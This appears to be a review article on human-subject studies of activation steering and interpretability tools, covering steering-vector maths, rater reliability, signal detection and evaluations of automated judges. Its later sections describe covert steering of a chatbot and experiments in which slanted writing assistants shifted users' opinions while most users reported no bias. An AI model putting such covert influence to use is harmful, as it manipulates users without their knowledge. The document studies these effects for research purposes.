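# Human-subject studies of steering and interpretability tools

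## What steering and interpretability tools do, and how people are tested with them

In human-subject studies of steering and interpretability tools, people read, use or judge what the tools produce. Both kinds of tool work on the inside of a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers while it runs. An interpretability tool shows people something about how a model produces its output. Engineers have mostly tested both with other software. Researchers use human subjects to answer questions that software cannot, such as whether readers notice a steered change, or whether seeing a model's internals helps people predict what it will do.

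### How activation steering works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, typically a few thousand long. This list is called the activation, written h, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Steering assumes that some properties of text, such as formality or cheerfulness, correspond roughly to directions in this space. Moving the point along one of these directions while the model is writing should therefore change that property in the text.

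In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot a slider that runs from budget to luxury. When asked where to eat dinner, the chatbot recommends Michelin restaurants if the slider is at the luxury end and casual chains if it is at the budget end.

Making such a slider starts with contrasting examples. Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 50 to 80 replies for each end of the scale. They then ran the replies through the model to be steered and recorded its activations, which gave them one set of activations for luxury and another for budget.

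The next step turns the two clouds into a single direction, the steering vector v. The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average budget activation from the average luxury activation. Another method trains a linear probe, a small classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum distinguishes luxury from budget. The weights then serve as v. A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, while a probe gives the most weight to the numbers that best separate them. Either method can capture an incidental difference, such as the luxury replies being longer. Bo and colleagues tried both, and the probe worked better on all five models they tested.

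During generation, the software then replaces the activation at the chosen layers:

h ← h + λv

Steering does not require retraining the model. The multiplier λ sets the steering strength. A positive λ pushes the model towards luxury, a negative λ pushes it towards budget, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Suppose an activation held only two numbers. If the luxury examples average (3, 1) and the budget examples average (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). An activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5) at λ = 0.5 and (1, 2.5) at λ = −0.5.

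Some studies vary this method. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, made vectors for six emotions using about 54,000 Reddit comments labeled by emotion. For each vector, they took the mean activation for one emotion and subtracted the average of the means for the other categories. They added the result at every layer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained their vector directly to make a model behave more, or less, as if it sought a relationship with the user.

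Values of λ can't be compared directly across studies. Diallo and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 0.35, Kirk and colleagues from −1 to +1, and the restaurant slider shows −100 to 100 but maps onto a working range of about −30 to 30. The effect depends on the length of v and on how many layers it is applied to, so a λ of 0.3 in one experiment may steer more strongly than a λ of 10 in another. In all of the studies, steering strength has an upper limit. Diallo and colleagues stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering frequently produced incoherent text.

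One could also prompt the model to suggest cheaper restaurants. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting, on two of Google's Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also doing more damage elsewhere, for instance to fluency or to the relevance of the answer. A good prompt is therefore probably the better choice for anyone who only wants the biggest change with the least harm. Steering suits human studies because researchers can vary a behaviour in small steps by changing λ. Kirk and colleagues chose it for this reason, and because participants cannot override it as easily as they can override a prompt. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which rules out closed commercial models. Bo, Diallo, Kirk and their colleagues all worked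 with open models from the Gemma and Llama families.

### Tools that read a model

Interpretability tools display information about a model without changing its activations. An explanation interface is a display that appears beside the model's output and shows users reasons, weights or internal readings.

Trait readings are the closest relative of steering. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, made difference-of-means vectors for eight traits, including empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and used them as gauges. A participant wrote instructions for a chatbot. The software took the activation a at the last token of those instructions and computed its projection onto a trait vector b:

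s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. A large positive s predicts that the chatbot will have the trait, and a negative s predicts that it will have the opposite trait. In the two-number example, the activation (2, 2) scores 0.89 on the luxury vector, and after steering at λ = 0.5 it scores 2.01. Adding λv always changes the score on v by λ‖v‖ at that layer, so the same vector can be used to measure a trait or to steer the model.

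Karny and colleagues showed the scores as a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. People saw the chart before they talked to the chatbot, so it served as a forecast of the chatbot's behavior, and the forecasts were better for some traits than for others. To check them, the researchers had another model write instructions that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The level accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the best-measured trait, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up).

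A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. It learns these directions, called features, without a list of traits chosen in advance. Many of them respond to a recognisable concept. People can browse the features on Neuronpedia, a public website, and can also use them as steering vectors.

Feature attributions are older, and here "feature" means a part of the input rather than a direction in the activations. Methods such as LIME and SHAP score how much each part of an input contributed to one output, for example how much an applicant's income and a missed payment each contributed to a loan decision. Saliency maps do this for images by colouring the pixels that mattered. Written explanations give the reasons in sentences, so they are the easiest kind to read, but they can be fluent and still be wrong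 about what the model computed.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels, which also apply to evaluations of steering.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool by having real users do the real task with it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the tool's help, and the researcher checks whether they make fewer errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation from another person would have helped them.

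Human-grounded evaluation tests lay participants on simplified tasks, such as picking the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a measurable stand-in for quality, such as how few terms an explanation contains, and computes it without testing people.

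In an application-grounded test of the restaurant slider, people would use it to plan a dinner they will pay for. In a human-grounded test, paid readers would score how expensive the recommendations sound. For the test without people, Bo and colleagues wrote a program that compares the chatbot's reply with Yelp reviews of the cheapest and most expensive establishments and scores which set it resembles more. Their user study falls between the two kinds of test with people, because the participants were real users with real preferences but worked on assigned tasks.

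Most steering research does not involve human subjects. Yang and colleagues score methods on 15 metrics, none of which uses a human reader; a small OpenAI model grades each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it expresses the target concept. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that the field typically uses a single language model as judge, and warns that nobody has sufficiently established how reliable such judges are for steering. Researchers leave people out mostly for practical reasons. The suite by Yang and colleagues covers up to 500 concepts, with many of the methods run at several strengths, and paying people to read all the responses would be impractical. Human experiments also need time and ethical approval. A paper that proposes a new steering method mainly has to rank it against older ones, and a cheap, consistent grader is enough for that if its grades are accurate.

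Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise hold that tests without people are most appropriate once human experiments have validated the stand-in. Some steering papers now check their automated judge against human ratings. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people scored 296 responses and ranked five methods in the same order as the judge, though the judge gave lower fluency scores. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten trained annotators rated responses to 50 prompts without knowing which method had produced which, and their ratings showed the same trends as the judge's. Other checks are more limited. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports 94% agreement with one annotator. The raters for *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) were its own authors, and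 even their ratings showed smaller differences between methods than the judge's did. Such agreement is good evidence that the judge ranks texts roughly as readers would, but it is little evidence of how the same people would find using a steered chatbot.

Diallo and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they wrote that all earlier work on activation steering lacked a human evaluation. A few people had rated steered text before, but only as a check on a metric, whereas Diallo and colleagues studied human perception itself.

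Research on explanations has the same gap, though its size depends on which papers are counted. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) measures the share among all papers on explainable AI. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) cite a figure of about 20%, which covers only projects that evaluate explanations. Tests on real tasks are even rarer in language research because each one is slow and specific to a single application, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains.

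### Raters, users and subjects

People take part in these studies as raters, users or subjects. Raters judge text. Diallo and colleagues had 190 participants each score 48 short outputs for six emotions and for comprehensibility, without using the model themselves. Users work with the tool. Bo and colleagues gave 14 people the slider and other steering controls, and Karny and colleagues had 80 people design a chatbot, some of them with the sunburst chart. Subjects are people on whom researchers measure a model's effects. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model at different steering strengths and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

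Results do not carry over from one role to another. Raters may agree that a text sounds luxurious while users find the slider useless, and a steered model could affect subjects who would never recognize its output among other texts. Kirk and colleagues addressed this by using both raters and subjects. Before the main trial, 297 people took part in a calibration study, which checked that raising λ made the model seem more relationship-seeking.

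The main outcomes across these studies are five:

- Perceived effect is how strongly people rate the intended property in a model's output.
- Perceived control is how far users feel that they determine the model's behaviour.
- A mental model is a person's working idea of how the system behaves.
- Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, which may or may not match how reliable it is.
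- Task performance is how well people do a job with the tool compared with doing it without.

Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies of explanations and found similar concerns, which they grouped as trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and machine. Studies with subjects also measure other outcomes, such as attachment and well-being.

### How the studies make comparisons

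In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through every condition. Each person's ratings are compared with their own ratings in other conditions, so a general tendency to rate generously cancels out. Diallo and colleagues had each participant rate all six emotions at all eight strengths, and Bo and colleagues had each participant use all four chatbots. The drawback is that one condition can affect responses to the next, so both teams shuffled the order.

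In a between-subjects design, each condition gets different people. Memories of earlier conditions can't affect the results, but differences between people no longer cancel out, so the study needs more participants. Karny and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both ran experiments of this type and assigned people to conditions at random. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the condition.

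An effect size measures how large a difference is, rather than how certain we can be that it exists. It can be expressed as a number of points on the rating scale. Diallo and colleagues report partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor accounts for divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value of 0 means the factor has no effect, and a value near 1 means its effect is dominant.

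Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It rises with the number of participants, which is why Diallo and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. Power is often low in this area because many studies are small. In the review *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 81 of 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants. A small study may find no difference even when one exists.

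## Whether readers perceive the effect of steering

To measure perceived effect, researchers might have participants read a story from a model steered towards fear and rate on a slider how much fear it conveys. Asking about fear affects the rating, because participants will then look for it. The rating therefore doesn't show whether they would have noticed anything without being asked.

A good study has participants rate the quality of the text and other properties that steering might change, as well as the intended one. Steering towards fear, for example, may also make a story sadder or turn it into nonsense. If participants rated only fear, a jumble of frightening words could count as a success.

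### The experiment on six emotions

Diallo and colleagues collected all of these ratings in one experiment, using readers recruited on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. To qualify, candidates rated five passages in which people recounted an emotional experience, and had to identify the dominant emotion in at least three. The 190 participants in the main study could therefore read emotion in text reasonably well, and less attentive readers might perceive weaker effects.

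A Llama 3 model wrote the texts in response to 19 prompts, such as requests for a fairy tale, a letter to one's parents or a comparison of coffee and tea. For each prompt, it wrote one text for every combination of the six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and the eight steering strengths (λ), which were 0.05 apart. The six texts at λ = 0 were identical.

Each participant got one prompt at random and rated all of its texts, which took 65 minutes on average. Ten people scored each text for all six emotions and comprehensibility, using sliders from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. The instructions were to rate the emotion the text conveyed, not the emotion the reader felt.

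### How the ratings changed with steering strength

Ratings of the target emotion rose for five of the six emotions. Disgust and fear rose the most, and they also show most clearly what happened to the text along the way:

| Steered towards | Rating (0–7) | λ = 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
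| Fear | Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Anger | Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.16 | 4.10 |

Readers' ratings of sadness in the texts rose from 1.35 without steering to 3.54 at full strength. Joy rose from 2.57 to 4.63 at λ = 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at full strength. It had less room to rise than sadness because readers already found the unsteered texts fairly joyful. Surprise fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at full strength.

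The six identical texts give a rough idea of the noise in these averages. Participants rated the same unsteered text six times, and the average anger rating for the six copies ranged from 0.91 to 1.08. For joy the range was 2.39 to 2.57. The rises for the five emotions are many times larger than that, so readers certainly saw a difference between the unsteered and the strongly steered texts. (The model wrote only one text per prompt for each emotion and strength, which limits how far the individual averages generalise.)

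Individual ratings varied widely around the averages. At λ = 0.20, disgust ratings averaged 3.21 with a standard deviation of 2.76, so many ratings must have been close to zero while others were near the top of the scale. Some of this spread comes from the prompts, since it is probably easier to work disgust into a customer's complaint than into a comparison of theatres and cinemas.

### Other emotions that moved with the target

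Readers also perceived disgust and, to a lesser extent, sadness in texts steered towards anger. At λ = 0.25, they rated these texts 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust, while sadness ratings had risen from 1.24 to 1.98. Steering towards disgust raised anger ratings from 1.00 to 3.09 at λ = 0.30, about as high as in texts steered towards anger. Steering towards fear also raised sadness ratings somewhat.

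One published example shows how this can happen. The model was steered towards anger (λ = 0.20) and asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, and it wrote about poverty. The children wear the same clothes every day, the mother does the laundry by hand because she can't afford a washing machine, and the father comes home exhausted and drinks beer in front of the television. Nobody in the text loses their temper. A reader could reasonably describe the text as angry about injustice or as sad.

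Diallo and colleagues attribute the spill-over to human perception, in which negative emotions overlap. That is plausible, but the vectors may also be partly responsible. The anger vector comes from Reddit comments labelled as angry, and many of those comments presumably express disgust as well. Asking readers to rate angry texts written by people, on the same sliders, would help separate the two explanations. If those texts also scored high on disgust, the overlap would be mostly due to readers' perception.

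Steering toward any emotion other than joy also lowered the texts' joy ratings. Under disgust steering, they fell from 2.49 to 0.06, so a text that a reader perceives as more disgusted has also lost the model's usual cheerfulness.

### The cost in comprehensibility

Up to about λ = 0.15, the texts stayed nearly as easy to understand as the unsteered ones. Beyond 0.15 to 0.20, comprehensibility fell, fastest for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. The surprise vector made texts harder to follow without making them more surprising. At λ = 0.35, the disgust texts scored 4.86 for disgust and 2.77 for comprehensibility, and the disgust score is hard to interpret because readers struggled to understand the texts.

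In their abstract, Diallo and colleagues recommend a moderate strength of about 0.15, which they say reliably amplifies the target emotions while keeping the text comprehensible. This is true, but the amplification is modest, since ratings of anger, disgust and fear had risen by only about a third of their full increase at 0.15. Most of the increase in disgust came between 0.15 and 0.25, where its rating rose by 2.56 points and comprehensibility fell by about one point. Making readers perceive a strong emotion therefore means accepting somewhat less comprehensible text, at least with this method, which adds the vector at every layer.

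*Psychological Steering in LLMs* found the same trade-off, using a different method to make the vectors and GPT-4o to judge most texts. Raising the strength of an emotion vector from 0.55 to 0.80 at all layers of a Llama model increased the share of texts with the intended emotion from 73% to 92%, but fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. A prompt with examples reached 87% at a fluency of 4.6, so the stronger vector produced the intended emotion slightly more often but in much less fluent text. However, prompting was much worse at producing intermediate levels. Asking for a mild or an intense version of an emotion gave about the same amount of it, while the expressed emotion changed smoothly with the strength of the vector.

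### What the effect sizes refer to

The abstract of the six-emotion study gives the strongest effects as partial eta squared values of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. These measure the effect of the target emotion, meaning which of the six emotions the researchers steered towards, but are easily mistaken for effects of steering strength (λ). The values for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

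Neither set of values fully isolates how much steering towards an emotion changes ratings of that emotion. Diallo and colleagues analysed each rating scale separately. For disgust ratings, the effect of target emotion compares texts steered towards disgust with texts steered towards the other five emotions, averaged over all eight strengths, including λ = 0, where the texts are the same. The effect of steering strength compares disgust ratings at high and low λ, averaged over all six target emotions. Only a sixth of those texts came from the disgust vector, so this average dilutes its effect. The interaction between the two factors shows whether λ changed disgust ratings more for some targets than for others. Its values are 0.238 for disgust and 0.179 for fear.

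For joy, steering strength has a value of 0.223, but this reflects a fall in the average joy rating across all six targets, from 2.48 at λ = 0 to 1.06 at λ = 0.35 (computed from the published means). The joy vector raised joy, but the other five lowered it by more in total. The effect of steering strength on surprise is also statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the surprise vector did not make texts more surprising. The abstract is correct that effects were significant across emotions and strengths, but this doesn't mean that all six vectors worked.

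Describing disgust and fear as the strongest effects is also slightly inaccurate. Joy has the highest value for target emotion (0.618), and the largest effect of steering strength on any scale is on comprehensibility (0.488). The averaging matters less for comprehensibility, because no vector made the texts much clearer and several made them much less clear. The means in the table above are a better guide to how much readers perceived than any of these values.

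### Agreement between readers

The abstract also reports high agreement between raters, with intraclass correlations of 0.71 to 0.87. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from differences between raters or random error. A value of 1 means that all raters gave each text the same rating.

When the scores of ten raters are averaged, the values range from 0.71 to 0.87, except for surprise, which reached only 0.28. For a single rater, they range from 0.24 for sadness to 0.43 for disgust, except for surprise, at 0.05.

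Averages are more reliable because the quirks of individual raters partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is approximately

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For sadness, r = 0.24 and k = 10 give R = 0.76. The published figure is slightly lower, at 0.71, because it is the average of reliabilities calculated separately for each prompt. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require 13 raters per text for sadness and 76 for surprise.

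The intraclass correlation for surprise may be low because steering hardly changes how surprising the texts are. When texts differ little in surprise, the correlation falls even if every rater reads attentively.

The higher figures mean that another panel of ten similar readers would probably produce similar averages, which is what matters for testing a steering method. The figures of 0.24 to 0.43 are closer to the situation of a person using a steered chatbot, who is a single reader. A developer can expect λ = 0.25 to make texts sadder for readers on average, without knowing whether a given user will find a given text sad.

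### Earlier human ratings of steered text

Diallo and colleagues describe their paper, published in *IEEE Access* in November 2025, as the first human evaluation of activation steering for emotional tone. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as activation steering.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, had nine annotators judge text that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generated while software edited its activations. At each token, the software calculates a small change to the stored activations that would make the desired topic or sentiment more likely, and applies it before the model generates the next token. Steering with a fixed vector skips this calculation, but in both methods a setting controls the strength.

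The annotators compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided whether a passage matched the target. They judged 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 passages to be on topic, compared with 46.9% of passages generated with edited activations, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. When the target was very positive or very negative sentiment, the share of matches rose from 19.3% to 39.6% and fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79. By 2019, there was already evidence from human readers that editing activations changes the perceived tone of a text and can make it less fluent.

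This study doesn't count if activation steering means adding a fixed vector. But *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, whose authors rated emotion-steered text themselves, came out in October 2025. The IEEE paper's conclusion more carefully calls its study the first systematic human evaluation. That claim is easier to defend, because nobody before had asked so many outside readers to rate the same emotions over a finely graded range of strengths. Kirk and colleagues followed in December 2025 with their calibration study, in which people ranked four responses at different strengths from most to least relationship-seeking.

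### Whether automatic scores can replace the readers

Diallo and colleagues conclude that automatic scoring can replace human ratings of text quality. In the abstract, they support this with an average correlation of 0.776 between human and model-based quality ratings, but in the body of the paper they report that figure for emotional intensity, not quality.

A language model rated the quality of each text by how clear and logical it was. Its scores and the human ratings of comprehensibility began to fall at about the same λ, and both ranked the emotions in the same order. This is decent evidence that researchers can use a model's ratings to find the steering strength at which text starts to break down, and so choose a safe range before any people take part.

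The evidence that an automatic classifier detects the emotions readers perceive is weaker than its correlations with human ratings suggest. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the human ratings and the classifier's scores at each of eight steering strengths (λ), then correlated the two sets of averages. The correlations were 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise. But any two quantities that both rise with λ will correlate strongly over eight points. In the published means, λ itself, which contains no information about the text, correlates with the human ratings at 0.97 for disgust, 0.97 for fear, 0.98 for sadness, 0.80 for joy and 0.96 for anger. That is about as high as the classifier's correlations for the first four emotions and clearly higher for anger. To show that the classifier detects what readers perceive,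 one would have to compare its scores with human ratings for individual texts at the same strength.

The classifier and the human readers also disagreed about texts steered towards anger. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Readers saw both emotions, and slightly more anger than disgust. Without human readers, the researchers might have concluded that the anger vector was really a disgust vector.

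For most other targets, the classifier's scores for unintended emotions stayed flat or fell as λ rose, so it missed much of the spill-over. This may be due to its design. Many emotion classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so a higher score for fear lowers the others, even if the text is both frightening and sad.

The sentiment classifier and the human annotators disagreed even more about another model in Dathathri and colleagues' 2019 experiment, a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had retrained to write positive text. The classifier rated 77.8% of its passages as positive, while the annotators rated 13.3% as positive. Part of the gap comes from the procedure, since the classifier scored each passage alone and the annotators saw it next to a competing passage that was usually more positive.

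Several teams that work with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy, have checked their language-model judge against people. Some of these checks are easy to pass because the texts being compared have very different scores. For *Steering at the Source* (2026), three people compared pairs of fluent texts in which the judge had scored one above 80 for the trait and the other between 10 and 30. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used pairs with one score below 20 and one above 70. Agreement on such pairs rules out a judge that is badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether the judge would rank a text at λ = 0.20 above one at λ = 0.15 when readers do.

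Checks over the whole range of scores are more informative, and their results vary. In *PERSONA* (2026), three experts and two language models rated 200 responses, and the models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.91 on average. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between its judge's scores and two people's ratings on 120 responses from different layers and strengths. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.95 with each other, so the judge's scores did not reflect something that both people noticed.

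Agreement on single texts can be far lower. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and automatic ratings of 300 texts from 25 unsteered models. For single texts, the correlation was 0.60 for guardedness and only 0.14 for deference, even though the researchers had picked the texts to cover a wide range of scores. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the guardedness correlation to 0.78. Automatic scores are therefore safest for comparing averages over many texts, on properties for which they have already been checked against human ratings.

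Researchers also rely on a judge's existing validation when they measure new properties or use new judges. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses an open model to judge steering on 53 traits. To validate this judge, the researchers compared its scores on three of the traits with GPT-4.1-mini's and relied on an earlier team's comparison of GPT-4.1-mini with human ratings.

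## What a perceptible change does not show

Readers gave higher fear ratings to texts steered towards fear, as the six-emotion experiment found. It is tempting to conclude that a chatbot steered in the same way would frighten its users or change their decisions. That conclusion runs together five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Rating on request: people can say how strongly a text shows a property when a researcher asks about it.
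- Perceptibility: people can tell steered text from unsteered text, or one steering strength from another.
- Noticing: people become aware of the change during ordinary use, without a prompt.
- Attribution: people put the change down to somebody having altered the model, rather than to the topic or to chance.
- Influence: the change affects what people think or do.

A rating study tests the first claim directly and gives some evidence for perceptibility. It does not test the other three.

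### Cases that separate the claims

Suppose a company secretly steers its restaurant chatbot towards luxury. One user immediately notices, without being prompted, that the suggestions are expensive, and she correctly guesses that the company has altered the model. She would rate the suggestions as luxurious and could tell them from the usual ones. But she then books the pizzeria she always goes to, so the change does not influence where she eats.

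*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar result with a biased AI that classified faces. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They knew the answer came from an AI trained for the task. They switched on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. The AI clearly influenced them, but they kept their answer on about two-thirds of the trials where they saw it disagree.

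Influence can also occur when people can barely perceive a change. Suppose an unsteered chatbot names an expensive restaurant first in 50% of its replies, and light steering raises this to 55%. Someone who sees a single reply can do no better than guess "steered" if the first restaurant is expensive and "unsteered" otherwise. With equal numbers of steered and unsteered replies, this guess is right only 52.5% of the time. But if 1,000 users each book the first restaurant on the list, steering adds about 50 expensive dinners, even if none of the users notices a change.

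### How to measure perceptibility

In the simplest test of perceptibility, a reader sees steered and unsteered texts in random order and labels each one "steered" or "unsteered". The hit rate H is the share of steered texts that the reader labels "steered", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unsteered texts that the reader labels "steered". A high hit rate alone is not evidence that the reader can tell the texts apart, because labeling every text "steered" would also give a perfect hit rate.

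Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. The theory assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of how steered it is, and that the reader says "steered" when this impression exceeds a personal threshold. If the impressions follow normal curves with the same spread for steered and unsteered texts, d′ is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations.

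For example, imagine a reader who judges 100 steered and 100 unsteered texts. She calls 70 of the steered texts steered, and also 40 of the unsteered ones. Her hit rate is 0.70, her false-alarm rate is 0.40, and

d′ = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

A reader who wants more evidence before he says "steered" might have a hit rate of only 0.31 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. His d′ is about 0.79, so he tells the texts apart as well as she does, although he catches fewer than half as many of the steered ones.

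A two-way forced choice largely removes this difference in caution. The reader sees a steered and an unsteered text side by side and has to pick the steered one, so a general reluctance to say "steered" no longer matters. Under the same assumptions, the expected share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The d′ is divided by √2 because the choice now depends on two varying impressions instead of one. For a d′ of 0.78, this gives Φ(0.55), or about 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

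A mean rating depends on both a reader's sensitivity and how they use the scale. Suppose one reader's fear ratings average 1 for unsteered texts and 2 for steered ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Another reader's ratings average 2 and 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The second reader's ratings rise by twice as much, but both readers separate the texts equally well, because each difference is one standard deviation (a d′ of 1). A third reader who rates everything at about 4 gives steered texts the same mean rating as the second, but can't tell the two kinds apart. Comparing each person's ratings of steered texts with their own ratings of unsteered ones reveals the third reader's lack of sensitivity, but it doesn't correct for some people using a wider range of the scale than others.

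Diallo and colleagues preferred sliders to forced choices because a reader can report that a text is both sad and angry, and by how much. Slider ratings can also be converted into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Researchers can pick a cut-off, such as 3, and calculate the share of steered texts that score above it (the hit rate) and the share of unsteered texts that do (the false-alarm rate). Repeating this for several cut-offs shows how well readers separate the texts, regardless of how generously they rate.

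A high d′ doesn't show that readers perceived the intended property. For example, readers could probably have picked out the texts strongly steered towards surprise just by their muddled sentences. It helps to ask "Which text is more surprising?" instead of "Which text is steered?" and to compare texts of similar fluency.

Readers also need to know what to look for. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports an experiment in which people tried to tell AI texts from human ones. Attitudes to AI did not consistently predict success, but among participants who got no feedback on their answers, those who believed that AI writes grammatically correct text did better. The AI texts were largely grammatical, so participants who expected mistakes may have been looking for the wrong sign. The researchers tested many correlations and advise caution in interpreting this one.

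### How the rating form directs attention

Diallo and colleagues told participants at the start that the study was about how people perceive emotions in written texts. Before reading any steered text, participants practised looking for six emotions in five screening passages, using the same six sliders as in the main study. Every later text came with the same six emotion words.

Naming an emotion makes readers look for it, and probably also gives them the words to describe what they find. Without a form, someone who read the story about the poor family in the 1980s might call it bleak, or just realistic. With the form, they have to express that impression on six sliders, so they may give a moderate score for sadness and a lower one for anger. The request to "select the intensity of each emotion" also suggests that there is some emotion to find, even though readers could answer zero.

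Listing all six emotions was still better than showing only a fear slider, because the form didn't reveal which emotion the researchers had steered towards in a given text. The cue also suited their question of whether people can perceive graded steering at all, since attentive readers are the most likely to notice it. For the same reason, the results probably overstate what a chatbot's users would notice while planning a trip or drafting a letter.

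To measure whether people notice steering, researchers have to ask them about the chatbot before naming the steered property. They could let people use the chatbot for an ordinary task, ask whether anything about it stood out, and only then show a form with the word "fear" on it. They would also have to ask users of the unsteered model the same question. Some of those users will also say it seemed gloomy or pushy, and their share is the false-alarm rate.

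### Influence on people who reported no bias

Three research teams have measured both whether a slanted model changed people's views and what people reported about the slant. All three used closed OpenAI models and slanted the output by means other than activation steering.

The earliest of these experiments used GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others were split into two groups and had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

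Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. In the group with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations on an interval scale, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they came from a writing task that took about six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so most had not simply let the assistant write for them.

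Jakesch and colleagues measured awareness by asking users whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those whose own view matched the assistant's noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. Separate raters labelled a sample of the suggestions and judged that 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side. People could therefore identify the slant when asked to label individual sentences, even though most users given similar suggestions did not report it.

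*Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of writing with AI, cites this experiment as evidence that opinionated models change attitudes "often without users' awareness". That reading is plausible, but the awareness question has weaknesses. Neither "agree" nor "disagree" is a good answer for a user who might see that the suggestions are one-sided and still find them reasonable. Nobody used a neutral assistant, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the hit rates of 10% and 30%. If 10% of people would also call a neutral assistant unbalanced, the users who agreed with the slanted one showed no awareness of its slant.

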